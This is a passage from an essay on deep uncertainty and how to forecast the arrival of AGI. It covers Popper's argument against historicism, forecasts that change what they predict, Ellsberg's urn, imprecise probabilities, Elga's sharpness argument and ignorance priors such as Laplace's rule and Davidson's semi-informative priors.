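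Many economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Kay's article *Radical uncertainty* quotes Milton Friedman, who explained in 1976 that he had not used it "because I do not believe it is valid". Friedman thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Kay and King reply in *Embrace radical uncertainty* that Friedman's side won largely because its theory was convenient and easy to express in mathematics. That may explain why economists adopted the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Both sides could also be partly right, because Friedman's claim is about how to describe people's choices, and a person could choose as if they held a probability that was badly wrong.

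### The RAND definition

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) wrote *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for governments whose decisions would still matter decades later. (This Popper is Steven, a RAND researcher, not the philosopher Karl.) The book defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: which models describe the forces that will shape the future, what probability distributions to give the important variables, and how to value the possible outcomes.

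The part about models fits transformative AI well. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI to whether existing methods will be enough, given more computing power and data. People who think so expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs some new ideas expect it in the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. The brain-based calculations that Narayanan and Kapoor found tenuous don't resolve this disagreement, because estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. But Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and they suggest watching whether systems trained in runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks.

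The part of the RAND definition about probabilities fits too, though less neatly. Experts do disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But disagreement within a group doesn't prevent any member from having a probability. Toby Ord, for instance, treats the disagreement as a reason to spread his own forecast over a century. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel go further than the RAND definition and count cases in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities as uncertainties that nobody can treat probabilistically. That seems too strong, because two meteorologists who give rain a 30% and a 50% chance also disagree, and nobody concludes that rain has no probability. The RAND definition doesn't specify how much disagreement is enough.

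The part about values applies better to policy than to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a field split between people who fear AGI as a threat to human existence and people who see it as an unmitigated good. Governments can hardly choose a policy without taking a side on this. But how good or bad AGI would be affects when it arrives only through what people do to hasten or delay it.

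The parties also disagree about what counts as AGI, a difficulty that the definition of deep uncertainty leaves out. Sarma and colleagues point out that, because AI's abilities are uneven, a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A forecasting question's resolution criteria can specify what counts as AGI, but only for that question.

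Other planners have graded uncertainty into levels. Warren Walker and various co-authors developed a scheme with four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The remarks about AGI here are invented.

| Level | What the planner can describe | What a person at this level might say about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, with small errors | "It will come in 2031, give or take a few months." |
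| 2 | Futures with probabilities | "There is a 25% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2036." |
| 3 | A few plausible futures without probabilities | "Either existing methods will be enough, or it will take new ideas, or progress will stall." |
| 4 | Many plausible futures, or none | "Almost anything could happen, and I can't list the possibilities." |

People make remarks like all four about AGI today, so the level of uncertainty can't simply be a property of AI. It depends on how much the speaker claims to know, and some speakers claim too much or too little. Climate researchers have long argued over whether to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Some say the science doesn't justify it. Others reply that readers will then supply worse probabilities of their own.

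Lempert and colleagues recommend that planners ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. A computer generates anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios, and planners look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. Lempert still holds this view, and warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The method depends on the scenarios being varied enough that one comes close to what actually happens, which is not guaranteed if the future depends on ideas that nobody has had.

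### Popper's argument

Karl Popper made the best-known case that no method could provide such a guarantee. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. Marxism was his main target. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow.
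3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on the growth of knowledge.

Popper gave a logical argument for the premise that we cannot predict tomorrow's knowledge. He argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because predicting a result in full would mean reaching it now, and then it would no longer be a future result. He still accepted some social prediction, such as economists predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

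In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept. He imagined a Stone Age forecaster who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. But describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so the invention is no longer in the future.

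The physicist David Deutsch extended this reasoning to probabilities. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguished prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, the claim to know what nobody can know yet. A player of Russian roulette can't predict the result but knows the possible outcomes and their odds. People in 1900 had not thought of the internet or nuclear power, Deutsch pointed out, so they did not consider either one unlikely. He argued that people can't assign probabilities to outcomes they can't list.

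### What the argument rules out

The premise that knowledge shapes history is hard to deny, but how far Popper's argument applies to AGI depends on how much new knowledge AGI requires. If companies could build AGI by using more chips, data and electricity with the methods they already have, the date would depend mainly on things that people forecast routinely, such as budgets and construction schedules. If AGI requires a fundamental discovery, the argument applies in full. The experts whom Sarma and colleagues describe disagree about whether it does, and this empirical question remains unresolved.

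Deutsch thinks a fundamental idea is missing. He wrote in Aeon in 2012 that a single idea might be all that stood between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. This doesn't imply that AGI is far away, because somebody could have that idea next month. Anyone who uses Popper's argument to show that AGI is distant is claiming to know how long an unknown idea will take to find, which Popper said nobody can know.

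The premise that tomorrow's knowledge cannot be foreseen is true of a discovery's content, almost by definition, but not obviously of its date. MacIntyre's forecaster had to describe the wheel to predict its invention. They could instead have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years, which could have turned out right or wrong without describing the wheel. Definitions of transformative AI and AGI likewise specify what the machine does or what effect it has. Alan Turing described a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation in 1950, when nobody knew how to build one.

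Mathematics provides an even clearer case. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. For more than 350 years, mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove but not how. Nobody in 1900 could have described Wiles's proof, but people could have estimated how long such problems tend to last. Suppose mathematicians had a list of 100 open conjectures 25 years ago and have since settled 20 of them. If the pace stays the same and the remaining conjectures are no harder, the chance that mathematicians will settle any one of them in the next ten years is

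1 − 0.8^(10/25) ≈ 0.085,

or about 9%. This estimate involves no knowledge of any proof. It could easily be wrong, for instance if a new tool made mathematicians much faster. And AGI has no obvious list of a hundred similar goals, so its forecasters have to choose a reference class, and their choice affects the answer.

Deutsch believed the argument rules out probabilities, but his point about unlisted outcomes doesn't apply to whether a system will meet the expert panel's definition of AGI by 2035, because that question has only two possible answers. He could still object that a probability without a good explanation behind it is prophecy. But such probabilities can be tested by scoring them, and if forecasters consistently beat a baseline, their probabilities contain information whether or not the forecasters can explain them.

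Deutsch has a much better case on the effects of advanced AI. Someone who lists ten ways in which society might change after AGI must leave some probability for changes that nobody has imagined, and there's no good way to decide how much. Knight similarly allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hesitated to call failing to foresee them an error of judgement. Law & Liberty's *What if the world we live in truly is as unpredictable*, which discusses King and Kay's book, notes that people may not recognise that an outcome is possible at all. People have discussed the arrival of AGI for decades, but they may well fail to recognise some of its possible effects. Forecasters can still ask broad questions, such as whether unemployment will exceed 20%, but the answers will leave out much of what people most want to know.

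### Reading the history of technology

Fisher and Severini treat the dispute over AI as a dispute about history. They divide its participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Some transformationalists consider the change inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the technical route to superhuman intelligence "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important", because people would get there one way or another. He thus accepted that people can't foresee new knowledge but denied that this makes its result unpredictable. Other transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider the change only likely.

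Sceptics differ too. The physicist Theodore Modis forecasts that progress will level off, while the philosopher Margaret Boden is much closer to an agnostic because she distrusts all long-term forecasts of technology.

Fisher and Severini say the two camps disagree mainly about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They argue that science cannot prove the answers. They are right that technical expertise in AI doesn't settle these questions, and that historians and philosophers should have a larger part in the debate.

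But some of their own examples show that events can test a reading of history. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity", which did not happen. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that internet use is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. They also cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether progress will accelerate.

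Fisher and Severini probably ask too much of transformationalists when they say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Progress only has to last long enough to reach AGI, so an S-shaped curve that flattened afterwards would do just as well. A forecast about what machines can do also doesn't require a view on whether they are truly intelligent. Their criticism works better against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who derives a date in the 2040s from a law of accelerating returns that he traces back to the Big Bang. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism, and Popper would surely have agreed.

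### Forecasts that change what they predict

People have sometimes forecast the results of unknown discoveries for decades, as with Moore's law. It began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing, when nobody knew the manufacturing techniques that would sustain that growth. But the law is a poor counterexample to Popper's argument because the forecast helped to bring about the result. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that rate. The American semiconductor industry based its official roadmaps on the law.

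Forecasts of AGI may work in the same way. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones may discourage investment. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. It's hard to tell how large the effect has been, because companies might have spent as much on AI anyway. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Keynes made a similar point about investors who copy one another.

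An event that reacts to predictions can often still be predicted. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of AGI by 2035 changes the real chance to *f*(*p*). The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Let *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, so that a higher forecast makes AGI by 2035 more likely. Publishing 20% is then inaccurate because it makes the real chance 30%, while publishing 40% makes the real chance 40%. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one accurate forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to forecasts.

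When a published forecast affects the outcome, there may be several accurate forecasts or none. If investors stay away when the published chance of AGI is 10% and invest heavily when it is 80%, both numbers could prove right, and evidence about the technology would not show which to publish. Suppose instead that a government would ban large training runs as soon as the published probability of AGI by 2035 reached 50%, and that the chance is 70% without a ban and 30% with one. Any forecast of 50% or more would trigger the ban and lower the chance to 30%, while any forecast below 50% would leave it at 70%, so no published forecast could be accurate.

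The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, each with its condition. At the deadline, a grader can score only the forecast whose condition was met. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a different reason. Officials cannot tell from an unconditional probability whether their own decisions would change it.

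## Whether "I don't know" commits a speaker to probabilities

Someone who agrees with Deutsch that nobody can put a probability on AGI still has to make choices that depend on when it arrives, and many decision theorists think that these choices give the agnostic away. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who acts has to choose between options, and so ranks some options above others.
2. If a person's rankings are consistent with one another, they match the rankings of someone who holds definite probabilities and weighs each outcome by them.
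3. So a consistent person who says "I don't know" has a probability distribution, stated or not.

If this is right, the speaker who answered "Nobody can know" when asked about AGI by 2035 had a probability for it but did not state it.

The premise about consistent rankings rests on mathematical proofs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched one in 1926, remarking that anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. The statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea using bets in the 1930s. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and another pays $100 if it does not. An agnostic who values each ticket at $60 will pay $120 for a pair that always pays $100. If they value each at $40, they will sell the pair for $80 and then have to pay out $100. They avoid a certain loss only if their two prices add up to $100. Prices of $35 and $65, for example, work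 like probabilities of 35% and 65%. The argument assumes that the agnostic has a single price for each ticket, at which they would either buy or sell it.

In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage used preferences instead of prices. He listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every outcome, and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Another is the sure-thing principle, which means that if two options give the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect which one the person prefers. Hardly anyone disputes the proof, but people disagree about whether a sensible person has to meet the conditions, and about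 how much we learn from the fact that someone chooses as if they had probabilities.

### Apples and bloxors

In *I don't know*, Yudkowsky (2006) published a conversation with a friend who thought that "I don't know" was sometimes better than a best guess. The friend asked how many apples were on a tree that neither of them had seen. Yudkowsky answered "10 to 1000". He said he would happily bet one dollar against a million that the tree had fewer than 20 apples, and concluded that he gave that outcome a "nonzero and significant probability", whether he admitted it or not.

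Accepting the bet shows only that he puts the probability above about one in a million, which few people would call significant. Bets at shorter odds would reveal more. If he accepted the bet at 10 to 1 and refused it at 3 to 1, his probability would lie between 9% and 25%. How precisely choices reveal a person's probabilities depends on the bets they are offered, and most agnostics have never faced a long series of bets on AGI.

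Yudkowsky distinguished what people should think from what they should say. An employee might tell the boss "I don't know" to avoid blame for a wrong guess, but the boss will then have to act without whatever the employee did know. Yudkowsky accepted the phrase between people with the same information. Neither he nor his friend knew the name of a man outside, but both knew that Michael was a more likely name than "Xpchtl Vaaaaaarax". He had no evidence about an alien's name, so he would spread the probability evenly over all possible names. This is an ignorance prior, a probability distribution meant to represent having almost no information.

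Many people who say that nobody knows when AGI will arrive may mean only that they have nothing to add to what their listeners know. They are often right, but both sides can still know quite a lot, such as that AGI is far less likely to arrive next Tuesday than at some other time this century.

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to Cowen's call for radical agnosticism, argues that anyone with no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other number needs an argument. Alexander concludes that Cowen can't call extinction a "distant possibility" on the basis of complete uncertainty alone. That seems right, but 50% doesn't follow from complete uncertainty either.

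### Dividing up the possibilities

Suppose an agnostic applies the 50% rule to AGI by 2030 and then to AGI by 2050. Both probabilities are 50%, so the agnostic has given no probability to AGI arriving in the 2030s or 2040s, despite claiming to know nothing about when it will arrive.

Alexander's rule is a special case of the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probabilities to outcomes when they have no reason to favour any of them. But those probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes. Keynes gave the example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he comes from France is one in three if people treat the three countries as equally likely, but one in two if they group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles.

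Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or colonise Venus, and someone with enough imagination could list a hundred possibilities, of which "they kill all humans" is one. Nobody would conclude that the risk was 1%, or that they could lower it to 0.5% by thinking of another hundred. Alexander uses the example against people who dismiss extinction by AI as one possibility among many. It is an equally good objection to arriving at 50% by listing only two possibilities, that the aliens kill us and that they don't.

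Using historical precedents instead doesn't remove the problem, because the estimate then depends on which precedents one chooses. Alexander notes that one person can point to about a hundred major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and put the base rate near 0%, while another can point to about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor and put it near 100%. He thinks each side must justify its choice of precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask much the same of forecasters.

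The problem is severe for dates, because people can describe the same ignorance in terms of time or speed. Suppose an agnostic knows only that AGI will take between 1 and 100 more years. If they spread their probability evenly over the wait, the chance of AGI within ten years is 9/99, or 9%. They could equally spread it evenly over the speed of progress, measured as the share of the remaining distance covered each year. That speed lies between 1/100 and 1, and AGI arrives within ten years if it is at least 1/10, which has a probability of 0.90/0.99, or 91%. Spreading probability evenly over one quantity therefore commits the agnostic to an uneven spread over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example of the same problem from climate science, where the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls describe one process.

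In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher John Norton concludes that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. He imagines someone waiting for a coded message about land and sea. In one code book, number 6 means "sea", and in the other it means "not sea". If the person is completely ignorant, learning that the other book is in use should not change how much they believe message 6. So they must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally, which suggests a probability of 50% each. But the same swap works for every message in the book, including "land and sea", "land but not sea", "sea but not land" and "neither". Exactly one of these four is true, so they can't all have a probability of 50%.

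Norton therefore gives every statement that might be true or false the same non-numerical degree of belief. Others have tried to save the principle of indifference. Eva's *Principles of Indifference*, for instance, restates it as a rule for comparing how confident we are in different statements.

Norton's argument is convincing about complete ignorance, but hardly anybody is completely ignorant about AGI. A completely ignorant person would believe "AGI by next Tuesday" as much as "AGI by 2100". Norton allows equal probabilities when people know enough to tell which division of the outcomes is right. His argument is also about belief, so it doesn't answer the argument from choice, since a completely ignorant person would still have to decide whether to retrain.

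### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but that no set of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one marble.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

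Many people prefer bet I, which pays on red, to bet II, which pays on blue, because they know that a third of the marbles are red. They also prefer bet IV, which pays on blue or yellow, to bet III, which pays on red or yellow, because they know that two-thirds are blue or yellow. But the first preference makes sense only if red is likelier than blue, and the second only if blue is likelier than red. Together they violate the sure-thing principle, because people switch from preferring red to preferring blue when the payoff on yellow changes, even though yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair.

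Many decision theorists see this as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on an unknown mixture may have rigged it. Some experiments have also found that such choices are rarer than people usually suppose.

If one draw settles both bets, I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III, so a person who chooses I and IV loses nothing unless they pay for the preference. Someone who paid $5 to swap II for I and another $5 to swap III for IV would end up with $90 for certain instead of $100. But an agnostic who prefers known odds to unknown ones only when other things are equal would not pay for the swaps, so it is hard to show that this preference is a mistake.

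Completeness is an even more doubtful condition. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. Someone torn between a job at an AI company and a job in medicine will probably still be torn if one of them offers an extra $100 a year, whereas someone indifferent between them would take the one with the bonus. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to the undecided person. Kaplan thinks completeness is sometimes wrong even as an ideal, because people who force themselves to rank everything claim more than their evidence supports.

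### Ranges in place of numbers

Imprecise probabilities can represent undecided people without giving up on probability. They describe a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, sometimes pictured as a committee. If the members' probabilities for AGI by 2035 range from 10% to 60%, the person's probability is that range. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly a third, while that of blue runs from zero to two-thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case within the range will prefer I to II and IV to III.

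The philosopher James Joyce defends such ranges by distinguishing the balance of the evidence from its weight. If a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the evidence is balanced and there is plenty of it. For a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, the evidence is balanced only because there isn't any. A single probability of 50% represents both coins the same way. Joyce would instead use a range for the untested coin, which could run from 0 to 1.

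Defenders of single numbers reply that the two beliefs differ in how easily they change. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely moves from 50% to 67% after seeing the untested coin land heads once. One more head from the tested coin moves their probability for that coin only from 50% to 50.5%. This explains why the two beliefs respond differently to new evidence, but not why anyone would rather bet on the tested coin.

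Someone with a range of probabilities can also refuse to bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035. Someone who gives that a single probability of 35% should buy the ticket for anything less than $35 and sell it for anything more. Someone with a range of 10% to 60% can refuse to buy or sell at any price between $10 and $60. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about markets, saying they would buy a bet on Hillary Clinton's election in 2008 at 23 and sell it at 29, but would buy a bet on the revival of a frozen person by 2040 at 8 and sell it at 44. Another reader replied that there was no rational reason to do this.

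An agnostic's view can be represented by a committee whose members each assign a probability to AGI arriving by 2035. If some members are certain that it will and others are certain that it won't, the committee's range is 0% to 100%. No evidence can narrow that range, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 0 or 1. An agnostic whose opinions can change must therefore leave such members out, which means making a claim about the odds.

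### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that it is never perfectly rational to hold a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. He begins with a case that seems to call for a range. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second, travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste looks silly, while a range such as 10% to 80% looks sensible.

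Elga then offers someone two bets in quick succession on some event, which could be AGI by 2035. The person knows that both bets are coming and will learn nothing in between.

- Bet A: lose $10 if the event happens, win $15 if it does not.
- Bet B: win $15 if the event happens, lose $10 if it does not.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain. With a single probability *p*, the expected gain is 15 − 25*p* dollars on A and 25*p* − 10 dollars on B. A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%, so everyone with a single probability takes at least one of them. For a person whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected gain on A runs from +$12.50 down to −$5, and on B from −$7.50 up to +$10. Neither bet is clearly good or bad, so they may refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do that.

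Elga considers several repairs. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then they would value a $100 ticket at exactly $45 and lose the supposed advantage of having no exact number. Refusing A could narrow their range to 60–80%, so that they would accept B. But then they would change their mind about the event without any new evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain because they have put on a poncho. Or they could plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her exactly the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused A, so he sees no reason why accepting it should be optional in one case and compulsory in the other.

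Several philosophers have answered him. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) and treats choices spread over time as evidence for the imprecise view. Chandler adds in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* that theories with single probabilities have serious trouble representing agnosticism. Isaac Levi, who helped develop the imprecise view, had accepted years earlier that a rational person might refuse both bets.

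Before the first bet, a person with a range of probabilities can see that taking both bets, for a certain $5, is better than refusing both, for nothing, because this holds at every probability in the range. They can therefore rule out refusing both and still refuse A, provided that they then take B. Elga denies, and his critics maintain, that the person must keep to this plan after refusing A. Elga admits that he has no further argument against anyone who thinks it fine to refuse both.

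Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, recommended Elga's paper to the Effective Altruism Forum and agreed with its conclusion. Elga says that rational people must have exact probabilities, but he leaves open that the same evidence might permit several different ones. An agnostic could accept Elga's whole argument, pick 30% for AGI by 2035, and still be right that nobody can justify 30% to someone who picked 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such numbers would also stand.

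### Imprecision about AI

The most detailed recent defence of imprecision on questions about AI is Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). It describes someone trying to decide whether working for a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research and governments time to catch up, but it might also favour less scrupulous developers, or let computing power build up for a sudden jump later. After a lot of thought, this person can't say whether the good effects are more likely than the bad ones, less likely or exactly as likely. An open letter calling for a pause then grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If they had judged the good and bad effects exactly as likely, this slight extra evidence should tip them, but it doesn't.

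His decision rule, which he calls maximality, is to prefer one action to another only if the first has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. This rule often permits several actions. Critics say that we still have to choose one, and that the choice reveals a probability. He answers that people can choose among the permitted actions on other grounds, such as a duty to stop ongoing wrongs. He also points out that the probabilities in Savage's theorem describe a person's pattern of choices and need not match what the person believes.

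This is a good answer for a campaigner or a donor, who may have moral reasons that don't depend on the odds. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to save for a pension or spend the money, who cares mostly about the consequences and has few other grounds for choosing. Maximality is also very permissive. DiGiovanni discusses an argument that, once we count all the long-run effects of population growth, the rule allows a donor to choose either a malaria charity or one that grants wishes to sick children. He replies that the problem is trying to weigh all consequences for everyone forever.

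Defenders of imprecision have made the same case about AI dates in online debates with forecasters. Someone might have good reason to think 2060 is too late for their median AGI date, but no reason to favour 2035 over 2040. They would then report 2035, 2040 and everything between as medians. A wide forecast like Toby Ord's, by contrast, has a single median of 2038. An imprecise forecaster may decline to state a median, or to say whether AGI by 2038 is likelier than not. Their range still excludes some answers, but it is awkward to grade because no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016).

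DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are also somewhat arbitrary, but thinks two rough boundaries are less arbitrary than one exact number. He accepts that precise forecasts beat chance in geopolitics, but doubts that this shows how precise to be about unprecedented events. How precise to be about AI is partly an empirical question, and forecasters' results on AI questions are more direct evidence than their results on elections.

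### What ignorance implies about the next ten years

Suppose an agnostic accepts the argument from choice and wants an ignorance prior for AGI, defined here as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. The field of AI began at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, and seventy years have passed without AGI. The agnostic must use only those facts to assign a chance of AGI within the next ten years. The answers below illustrate what different rules imply. They ignore everything people have learned about AI, so they should not be read as estimates.

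| Rule | Calculation | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule of succession | 10/81 | about 12% |
| Remaining time scales with elapsed time | 10/80 | 12.5% |
| Davidson's method, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 10/379 | about 2.6% |
| Wait spread evenly in its logarithm, from 1 to 1,000 years | 1/3 | about 33% |

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by regarding every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), which is now 1/72. The probability of ten more failures is

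71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 10/81 for success.

The scaling rule assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the whole wait for AGI. After seventy years, the wait will end within ten more only if we are now at least 70/80 of the way through it, which has a probability of one in eight. The same reasoning gives an even chance that AGI will take at least another seventy years. The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this kind of argument famous in 1993.

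The two rules are nearly the same, so the closeness of 12% and 12.5% doesn't confirm either figure. If Laplace's trials last a month instead of a year, his rule gives 120/961, and as the trials get shorter the answer approaches 10/80, or 12.5%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found the starting point of Laplace's rule absurd. Somebody applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, although people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The same person would have given it a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, or 99% if they had counted each month as a trial instead of each year.

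Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and the forecaster learns from failure at the rate he prefers, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). After seventy failures, the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/(*N* + 79). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

Davidson chose *N* by considering how long other ambitious but feasible technologies took and how often inventions transform work, among other comparisons. He called all of these arguments weak. He settled on 300, within a range from 100, which gives 5.6%, to 1,000, which gives 0.9%. Choosing 300 amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries. After seventy years of failure, the same rule gives AGI an even chance of arriving within the next 369 years.

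Counting calendar years probably understates how much effort has gone into developing AGI. Davidson also counted trials by the growth in research effort and in computing power, both of which were rising fast, and this raised his estimates. In 2021 he weighed these versions together, included a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Karnofsky concluded in *AI Timelines* that we "shouldn't be too surprised" if transformative AI came soon, because AI research has a short history and investment in it was growing quickly.

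*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated explanation of Davidson's method, drew a comment from a reader who thought "first trial" had no clear meaning and called the method useless. Davidson does not take the trials literally, and argues that his results depend on the inputs rather than on the idea of trials. But this concedes the main point, because the result comes mostly from *N*, which is a judgement about how hard AGI is to build.

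The logarithmic rule gives equal probability to waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years. People often favour it when they don't know even the order of magnitude of a quantity. It improves on the even spread, which gave both 9% and 91%, because it gives the same answer whether we describe the wait or the speed. Norton still denies that it represents complete ignorance. The usual argument for it is that someone who measures time in seconds and someone who measures it in minutes know equally little, so they should use the same formula. Norton replies that their situations aren't quite the same, because both know that one set of numbers will be sixty times the other.

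The logarithmic rule also needs endpoints and a starting date, and ignorance gives no basis for choosing them. If the shortest possible wait is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 33% to 51%. If we measure the wait from 1956 instead of now, and account for the seventy years already passed, the chance falls from 33% to 5%.

An agnostic can't derive a probability of 12% from ignorance alone, because someone equally ignorant can get 2.6% or 33% from rules that seem just as neutral. Anyone who picks one of these rules is adding an opinion about how hard the problem is or how to measure the time until AGI. People who argue that AGI is near because we know nothing are also adding an opinion of this kind.

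None of the rules makes the chance of arrival within ten years negligible either. For Davidson's formula to put it at one in a thousand, *N* would have to be about 9,900, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 10,000 years of work. A person may have reasons to believe that, but they would then be relying on beliefs about AI rather than on ignorance. Evidence that the rules leave out can raise or lower these estimates. Davidson wrote in 2021 that AI was then so far from AGI that his near-term figures were too high. Since then, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

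An agnostic who finds all four rules reasonable and sees no way to choose between them could keep them all and hold an imprecise probability of 2.6% to 33%. Under DiGiovanni's rule, they should still take any precaution that would be worth taking if the probability were 2.6%.

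## What a policy recommendation implies about the odds

People who decline to give a probability for an AI disaster often still recommend government action to address it. Their advice can reveal something about the odds they are acting on, because a precaution that makes sense if a disaster is fairly likely may be a waste of money if it is extremely unlikely.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody takes a certain precaution, and let *L* be the loss that the disaster would cause. The precaution costs *C* and cuts the probability by a fraction *r*, from *p* to (1 − *r*)*p*. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus the cost. The precaution therefore pays if

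*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

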